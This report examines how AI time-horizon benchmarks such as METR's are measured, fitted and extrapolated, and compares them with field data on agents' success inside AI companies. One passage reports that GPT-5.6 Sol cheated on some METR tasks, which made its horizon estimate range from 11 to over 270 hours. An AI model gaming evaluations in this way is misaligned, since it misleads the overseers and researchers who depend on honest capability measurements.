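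Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted constants close to zero. A penalty on β can make the curve too flat, and if a model solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

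Cheating has had a far larger effect than that. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, while the horizon grew only fourfold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. Any horizon quoted for this model therefore needs to come with the counting rule.

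METR responded to the ceiling with a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

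A working week is about 40 hours, well above the old ceiling, but the figure is rounded and third-hand. It also comes from a different task suite than the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, and Costa's comparison of versions 1.0 and 1.1 gave good reason not to assume that changing the suite multiplies every horizon by the same amount.

The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two kinds of task are a small sample, but both are very different from tasks whose answers a program can check, which are the easiest for developers to train models on. A long horizon on checkable tasks evidently doesn't guarantee good results on open-ended ones.

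### Human time as a label of difficulty

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by fitting the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks in four ways. The first, METR's original method, gives each model its own α and β. The second, which METR had also tried, uses one β for all models. The third replaces the straight line in log time with a flexible curve shared by all models. The fourth adds a latent difficulty for each task, so that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and allows related tasks to be similar in difficulty.

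To compare the methods, they fitted each one to about four fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been in the test set. The two flexible methods predicted better than the shared-β method on all 12 accuracy measures. For most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of, so the evidence for the flexible methods comes from the pooled results.

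The flexible curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for a model than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The methods disagree most about models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those of GPT-4's generation. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's published intervals. The methods nearly agree on the strongest models, so their disagreement gives no reason to revise the recent figures. But it does affect comparisons with earlier models, because an early rise from 4 to 15 minutes may represent little improvement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. None of the four methods uses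 release dates, so the fitting procedure does not create that growth.

They also found that repeated runs add less information than one might expect. If the original curve were right and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but in the data 83% were. Running a model ten times on one task mostly shows whether it can do that task, so estimating the horizon more precisely requires more tasks.

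The fourth method also estimates each model's ability directly, on a scale with no unit. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the method's own horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore measure relative ability well even if their values in minutes are inaccurate. If so, a published horizon of 10 minutes can place a model correctly relative to other models and still be wrong about the length of tasks it completes half the time.

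In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor measure of its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to use human time for video understanding, where it correlated little with models' success. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak correlation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue beyond the longest tasks in the old suite. It could flatten or steepen, so it needs checking again on METR's longer tasks.

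These estimates assume that the human times are correct. A pseudonymous forum post, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), tested how much errors in those times would matter. Allowing for the small number of attempts and for guessed times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 could be 5 hours or 28.

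Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, since an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor does not change the ratio between two models' horizons. The ratio would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to better engineers. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the recent horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

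### Inferring task length from model results

Timing skilled people is expensive, so *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer how long a task takes people from how well models do on it. It uses the same formula as Ho and colleagues, but applies it to individual tasks rather than whole benchmarks. Fitting the formula to models' results puts all the tasks on one difficulty scale, but that scale has no natural unit.

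Liu and colleagues converted difficulty into time using 170 METR tasks with human completion times. The logarithm of the time rose roughly in a straight line with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. A task three units harder than a ten-minute task should take a person about 10 × 2.26³ = 115 minutes. They then estimated human times for tasks in other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The resulting horizons doubled about every six months, close to the seven months METR had first reported.

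This validation is only partly independent, although Liu and colleagues describe it as independent. The results on other benchmarks are new evidence about the models, but the conversion to minutes comes entirely from METR's tasks, so any error in METR's human times carries over. The flat band between 2 and 30 minutes is another weakness. In that range, tasks of about the same difficulty can take people very different lengths of time, but a straight line gives about the same estimate for all of them.

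The method also can't reliably estimate the difficulty of a task that no model has solved, so Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of Cybench. For tasks near or beyond the limit of what models can do, METR still has to time people or ask experts to guess.

### Realism, sampling and the 50% bar

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (2026), one of the critiques that Nguyen and Fithian cite, objects to the chart's realism and its sampling. Lee makes a similar point about realism. METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, or colleagues disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well.

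The human times also come from engineers who know the field but are new to the task. An expert in the exact area might finish up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. What METR counts as a five-hour task could then take the person who maintains the code half an hour. Companies' own records show lower success rates for tasks of a given length than the METR chart suggests. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate in October 2026 on research tasks that take people two to four hours.

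The forum post *How to game the METR plot* noted that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' horizons. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was training its coding models for such work. A developer could therefore raise its models' horizons considerably by collecting more training problems of those two kinds. The post argues that the chart measures what developers are already concentrating on, so the gains may not extend to other work. It doesn't accuse any developer of choosing training problems to improve its results on the chart.

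Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, which helps with sample size. But the added tasks came from METR's existing collection of software problems, so they don't address the criticism of how tasks were selected. The open-ended tasks of November 2026 address it better, and the poor results on them suggest that the criticism had some merit.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticized the chart since its first version. In *The latest AI scaling graph* he granted that some of it made sense but warned that an intriguing graph needn't mean very much. He objects, among other things, to the 50% success threshold, since few people would rely on a tool that fails half the time. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* wrote that 50% success can transform a researcher's work if the researcher checks every result and keeps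 the good ones, but that it is a disaster if the output goes straight to a customer, where the commenter thinks 95 to 99.9% is required.

When a model has a 50% chance of completing a task, trying it once saves labour on average only if checking the result takes less than half as long as doing the task by hand. Suppose the task would take a person 16 hours, and the person does it by hand if the model fails. If checking takes 2 hours, the expected total is 10 hours, made up of 2 hours of checking and an average of 8 hours of manual work, so the person saves 6 hours. If checking takes 8 hours, the expected total is 16 hours and the person saves no time.

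METR also publishes 80% horizons, which partly answer the objection. In the small fit above, the 80% horizon was about a sixth of the 50% horizon. The same curve gives a 95% horizon of 25 minutes and a 99% horizon of 3 minutes, but these are guesses, since the model attempted nothing shorter than an hour. To measure a 99% horizon properly, METR would need hundreds of varied tasks at every length and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would pass only 98%, so its 99% horizon would be zero.

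### What a horizon figure supports

A careful statement about Claude Opus 4.5 might read, "On version 1.0 of METR's software tasks, it succeeded about half the time on work that takes a skilled newcomer around five hours, and the true figure could be anywhere from two to twenty hours." The sentence is clumsy, but omitting any part of it could mislead readers. Readers who aren't told the kind of task will apply the figure to office work in general, and without the word "newcomer" they will think of their experienced colleagues, who may be much faster.

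METR stresses that the horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, and that models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that it can work alone for five hours. The chart also doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace.

Large differences between models are safe to report, but small ones are not. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 200 times GPT-4's, and none of the errors discussed here comes close to that size. But the interval for Opus 4.6 includes values below the estimate for GPT-5.2, so the chart can't establish that the newer model's horizon is twice as long. Even if it could, calling the model twice as capable would require a separate argument about how much harder the longer tasks are, because the horizon measures how long tasks take humans.

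A graph should show "at least 16 hours" as a lower bound. Plotting it as exactly 16 hours, next to the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, would make progress appear to slow at the point where METR ran out of long tasks.

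## Fitting a trend and carrying it forward

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% time horizon: 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year. The three figures rest largely on the same measurements, and anyone who wants to predict when AI will reach some level has to choose between them. They also have to decide which models to include, what kind of curve to fit, and how to test whether the curve predicts anything.

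### The time window and the models

Errors in individual measurements distort a trend less over a longer window. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months, and the estimates for the first and last models could each be wrong by a factor of two. Over one year, the two real doublings could look like anything from zero to four. Over four years, the eight real doublings could look like anything from six to ten, which gives a doubling time between 4.8 and 8 months. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* criticizes METR's chart because noise hides the trend over shorter periods, though it is visible over several years. The post describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as obviously more capable than GPT-4, which came out 15 months earlier, yet their confidence intervals overlap substantially.

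A trend fitted to a short window shows a real change in the rate sooner. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that applied METR's method to cybersecurity tasks. The time horizon doubled every 9.8 months when measured from 2019, but every 5.7 months when measured from 2024. A forecast based on the second figure assumes that whatever sped up the growth will last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute.

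A one-off gain can also look like faster growth. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months for two years, and a new training method adds two more doublings midway through. The horizon then doubles six times in two years, or once every four months on average. Someone who extends that average will predict six doublings for the next two years, but without another such method there will be only four.

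Forecasters usually fit the line only to models that set a record when they came out, so that weaker or cheaper models don't lower it. But a model whose score is too high by luck is more likely to count as a record than one whose score is too low. Because METR's estimates have become noisier over time, this bias may make the line too steep. METR also warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and in summer 2026 it had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

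Costa's comparison of the two versions of METR's test suggested that the tasks also affect the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on version 1.0 and 131 days on version 1.1. The new version made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

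### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a good procedure to copy. Epoch tried many combinations of these choices and looked for conclusions that held under most of them. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code under tight limits.

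Epoch prepared four versions of each dataset. One included only models that set a record on release, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a daily series, one by carrying the best score forward and the other by drawing a straight line between consecutive records. Drawing the line prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

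Epoch then fitted eight kinds of curve. The simplest was a single straight line, which means a constant rate. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. A third allowed a break in the line wherever the data supported one. The other five were curves that speed up continuously. The mildest accelerates only logarithmically, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

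A flexible curve can always fit past data at least as well as a simpler one that it contains as a special case, so a close fit is weak evidence. Epoch therefore tested each curve on data not used to fit it. For the time horizon, the researchers fitted every curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added one observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. To check how robust the ranking was, they repeated it with individual observations or blocks of data left out, and kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these variations.

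On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The two separate lines predicted best across these measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on in recent training. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change in pace.

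The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check. The data are therefore good evidence of acceleration on checkable work, but not in AI capabilities generally.

They can't establish what comes next either. Several of the continuously accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. If the two-line account is right, progress has settled at a faster but constant rate, whereas the accelerating curves imply that the rate will keep rising. The resulting forecasts differ little over six months but enormously over five years.

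The test has two further limitations. Epoch chose its curves in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived, so the success of the two-line fit doesn't show that a forecaster in early 2024 would have thought of it. Epoch also designed the comparison to detect acceleration, and none of the eight curves levels off toward a ceiling. The curves that allow a break could capture a slowdown that had already happened, but the comparison provides little evidence about whether progress is approaching a limit.

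### An exponential or the start of an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, considered the possibility that Epoch's curves leave out. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Their fit placed the inflection point, where growth in minutes stops speeding up and begins to slow, at 6 June 2025, about eight months before they published in February 2026.

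An S-curve for the horizon *h* at time *t* can have the form

h = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/d))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection, and d is the doubling time at the start. Long before the inflection, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is almost exactly the exponential K × 2^((t − t₀)/d). Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection later by one doubling time leaves this early part unchanged. Early data can therefore reveal the doubling time but not the ceiling.

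The table compares an exponential with an S-curve that has the same start and a ceiling of 32 hours.

| Position relative to the inflection | Exponential, hours | S-curve, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 doubling times before | 1 | 0.97 |
| 3 before | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2 before | 8 | 6.4 |
| 1 before | 16 | 10.7 |
| At the inflection | 32 | 16 |
| 1 after | 64 | 21 |
| 2 after | 128 | 26 |

METR's estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, and the curves don't differ by that much until the inflection point. A forecaster looking at one model at a time would be unlikely to notice the bend before then. This is why METR rejects S-curve fits to its own data. Small changes in the early points produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

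Ge and colleagues' measure of fit also pulled the inflection toward the present. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues instead minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) counts about a thousand times as much as one on the first GPT-4 (5.4 minutes). Their curve therefore follows the last year or so of models closely, and the earlier rise has little effect on it. By this measure the S-curve's error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the S-curve has an extra constant to adjust, and METR did not choose its line to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

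Their simple S-curve failed within months, as later models exceeded the ceiling it implies. That ceiling is twice the curve's height at its inflection in June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same version of the test, though its interval went down to 110. Opus 4.6 followed with 12 hours on version 1.1. Even if the new version raised the ceiling by 55%, as it did GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would be only about 5.2 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6, so even the lower end is just above that ceiling. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is further above it.

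Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which has fared better so far. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI system's basic ability and one for its reasoning, with inflections in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing steeply until the last inflection and then levels off. This result is a precise version of Gwern's stacked sigmoids, and it implies that the exponential continues only if developers keep finding new methods as productive as reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the two were still too close for Opus 4.6's result to show which was right.

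By the time the two curves diverged, METR's old tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. News reports say that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people a working week, and they give a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures are evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but they are second-hand and come from a different set of tasks. Ge and colleagues regard continued exponential growth as plausible and never claimed to have shown that a plateau was coming. They wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and that point holds even though their simpler curve failed.

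*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful method. It fits abilities, task difficulties and the trend over time together, using METR's results up to GPT-5.2. Four trends fitted the data about equally well. One was the usual exponential growth in the horizon, two grew faster than that, and one levelled off. A commenter objected that the alternatives would not match models from before 2023, but the four still scored almost the same after the author added the older data. Preferring one of them therefore requires a reason from outside the data. If the trend levels off, models almost never reach tasks that take a person a month, but under the other three trends they are certain to do so eventually.

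### From 12 hours to a working month

Even a forecaster who accepts the exponential gets a wide range of dates. A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the wait in days. The table also shows the wait calculated from each end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, as Metavert read it from METR's data file in October 2026.

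| Doubling time | Starting at 60.6 hours | Starting at 12 hours | Starting at 5.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 130 days | 337 days | 441 days |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 191 days | 497 days | 651 days |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 287 days | 747 days | 978 days |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the middle column gives January 2027, June 2027 and February 2028. The whole table runs from June 2026 to October 2028. These earliest and latest dates are less far-fetched than they may look, because a true horizon of 60 hours for Opus 4.6 would be evidence of a faster trend, and one of 5 hours would be evidence of a slower one.

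Other reasonable choices shift the dates further. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did very well, and METR found no sign of cheating. At a doubling time of 131 days, starting from the lower figure delays the date when the horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) by 97 days. Requiring success 80% of the time delays it much more, from June 2027 to August 2028, because the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of 167 hours.

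The earliest date in the table, June, has passed. The best models of autumn 2026 reportedly manage tasks of about a working week, and if that is right, models had not reached a month by June. The three doubling times predict horizons of roughly 63, 37 and 25 hours seven months after Opus 4.6. The reported figure of about 40 hours is closest to the middle prediction, but either of the other doubling times could also give 40 hours if the starting value for Opus 4.6 were different.

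A fair forecast from these data is that, if the horizon keeps growing exponentially, models will probably have a 50% chance of completing month-long software tasks like METR's sometime between early 2027 and 2028. A forecast of a single month relies on several unstated choices.

### Trends that changed within months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some of the tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, an estimate from November 2025. By February 2026, AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends,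 and it is unclear whether they are part of a new, faster trend.

Doubling every eight months means growing 2.8-fold in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means growing 5.9-fold. Someone who used the eight-month figure in November to plan for the following year would have expected about half the growth implied by the 4.7-month figure AISI adopted three months later.

The revision could partly reflect a change in method, so it should not be read as a measurement of how much progress sped up over the winter. As quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the February figure covers the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, counts tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and limits them to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If the November figure covered the same period under the same conditions, the total since late 2024 would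 have gone from about 1.5 doublings to 3.2 in three months. That is possible, but part of the difference could come from a change in the period, the tasks or the token limit, and a reader comparing the two figures should check all three.

Mythos Preview also prompted people to ask whether a single model had started a new trend. Anthropic announced it two months after Opus 4.6, but Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it appeared to represent about six months of progress on Anthropic's own capability index. Based on its position on that index, he expected it to have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours.

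Going from 12 hours to 40 in two months would mean doubling every five weeks. At that pace, models would have reached a working month by June 2026. But the expected 40 hours lies well inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so the two models might not differ on this measure. The doubling time also depends on which model is used for comparison. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025, and going from that to 40 hours would mean doubling about every ten weeks.

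Todd did not extrapolate in this way. He called Mythos "just a single data point" and noted that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index. He thought it most likely that the jump was a fluke or that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it could not keep increasing at that rate. He said the next one or two major releases and the 80% horizon for Mythos, which he expected to be about six hours, would show whether the trend had changed. This is a sensible standard for any claimed break, because one point above the line may be an error or a one-off gain. In either case, later models should fall back toward the old trend or continue parallel to it.

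### How errors grow with distance

Other technologies offer a much longer record of what happens when people extend trends. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. From each year in the data, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the five yearly changes up to that point, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

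Their method takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost and extends it from the latest value. It treats progress as a random walk with drift, in which a good or bad year shifts all later costs instead of fading away. The expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's yearly noise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where *m* is the number of past yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead. The term τ comes from future surprises adding up. The term τ²/m comes from not knowing the true rate of progress, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back.

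The square root of this formula gives the typical size of an error, again in units of yearly noise.

| Years ahead | Error with 5 yearly changes | Error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

For solar panels, the yearly noise was 0.15 in natural logarithms, so a typical ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would miss by a factor of about 3.2, and one based on sixteen changes by a factor of 1.9. Across all the technologies, the actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. With a correction for this, the formula matched the errors well. The trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

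This record makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the whole period was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

Replacing time with another variable may not improve forecasts much. Under Wright's law, costs fall as the total amount produced so far grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on time and found that, in the vast majority of cases, their errors were in the same direction and similar in size.

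The results on record length matter most for AI. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs kept improving with longer records, up to the 16 years they tested, so the longest window is generally the best choice. AI may be an exception, because in Epoch's test separate lines predicted unseen results better than a single one. A forecaster who uses a short window without such evidence should expect less accurate forecasts.

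Short windows also make it hard to estimate the size of the error. The formula works only with more than three yearly changes, and the 89-day doubling time comes from about two years of data. Using quarterly changes would give a larger *m*, but models released a few months apart often share methods and data, so the changes are unlikely to be independent.

The noise may also be larger for AI. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Measured in natural logarithms, yearly noise rose by about 0.76 for each unit of yearly improvement. The fastest of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 units a year. Even at METR's slowest doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon grows by 1.29 units a year. Nobody knows whether the relation holds at that rate, or for time horizons as well as costs. If it does, forecasts of the time horizon will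 have larger errors than forecasts made from an equally long record for any technology in the study.

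## Checking benchmark trends against real work

Field evidence is data on what AI does in real work, such as how often a company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) finish what its staff ask of them. It includes many difficulties that benchmark designers remove, such as vague requests, old code and results that a colleague has to approve. But workers choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change as models improve, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same tasks.

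A success rate measured at work can therefore change even if the models don't. At OpenAI, agents succeed 79% of the time when researchers ask them to monitor a training run, but only 25% of the time when asked to write code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers asked for equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 52%. If they grew more ambitious and asked for four coding jobs for every monitoring job, the rate would fall to 36% with the same agents.

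### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026 and a fuller set in November. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, so a task could count as a success even if the agent hadn't worked alone.

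Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures shouldn't be added to this series because they are for tasks that agents complete on their own, and OpenAI had also updated its method.

According to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The September data suggest that such a change would have raised the success rate. Between January and August, researchers greatly increased their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Agents do unusually well at both, succeeding on 72% of technical questions and 79% of monitoring tasks.

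This probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If all the other requests were as hard as the coding jobs, monitoring would have to grow from none of the requests to about two in five to raise the average from 25% to 46%. The models almost certainly improved too, but these rates alone don't show by how much.

### Naam's comparison

In November the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used the companies' data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He had already expressed scepticism about self-improving AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

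In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. For newer models, he estimates the horizon using a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five points on the ECI. He then compares these estimates with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside AI companies, which he puts at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

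Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour, raising it above what OpenAI's data show, because some requests are ambiguous or impossible and some failures come from the tools that the agents use. He also allows for a possible tenfold difference in speed between METR's engineers and an expert who knows the code, but he points out that both gaps are much larger. He attributes them to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can score.

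Naam also claims that the gap is growing. He writes that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He grants that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about benchmarks and doesn't fault the people who made them, since they had no field data at the time.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's time horizons and the ECI as evidence that very advanced AI is near.

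### Two clocks and impossible requests

Naam's ratios compare times obtained in different ways. METR's times mostly come from people new to the task, while OpenAI estimated how long a person would take, and its staff know their own systems. If this difference in familiarity accounted for a full factor of ten, gaps of 33 and 41 would shrink to 3.3 and 4.1. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, though, so the remaining gaps are probably larger.

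The benchmark figure in the ratio is also uncertain, because it was converted from an ECI score. METR measured 4 hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That ratio is less than half of Naam's, but it may be too low because Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using in October.

Impossible requests can greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task gets twice as long, and it has an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, on two-hour tasks. If 10% of requests are impossible, the model has to complete eight in every nine of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. That requires odds of 8 to 1, which it reaches only on one-hour tasks. If 15% of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to half an hour, and if 20% are, it falls to zero.

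The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible requests. For the same model, it is 8 hours if every request is possible and 4.8 hours if a fifth are not. Naam tried to correct for impossible requests and says his conclusions hold under different assumptions. But the more sensitive measure can fall from two hours to half an hour if 15% of requests are impossible, so it depends heavily on getting the correction right.

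### Whether the gap is growing

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Each of the two groups of tasks can be assigned the midpoint of its time range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through both points, then gives the task length for any success rate.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
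|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row supports Naam and matches his figure of 16 minutes for October, although this calculation makes no adjustment for bad requests. But the 50% horizon grew at a rate close to that on METR's benchmark. The 80% values are also less reliable because they are far below the length of the shortest tasks used in the calculation.

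At the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's newest tasks, the benchmark horizon would grow 3.8-fold in seven months. If that doubling time applies at both success rates, the gap between the benchmark and workplace horizons grew by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% success rate and about 3 at 80%. Naam therefore seems to be right that the gap is growing, but the estimate of how fast depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

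A constant share of impossible requests can't explain why the 80% horizon grew so slowly, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor in March and October. The share may have risen, researchers may have begun to hand over trickier short tasks as they came to trust the agents, or the agents may really have improved less on short tasks than on long ones. The published success rates are consistent with all three explanations.

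Earlier evidence suggested that the gap stays about the same size. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR's original study found that messy conditions hinder AI more than people, but that AI improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. Those results predate the models in Naam's comparison. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing. The claim that it is growing therefore rests on a few months of data from a single company.

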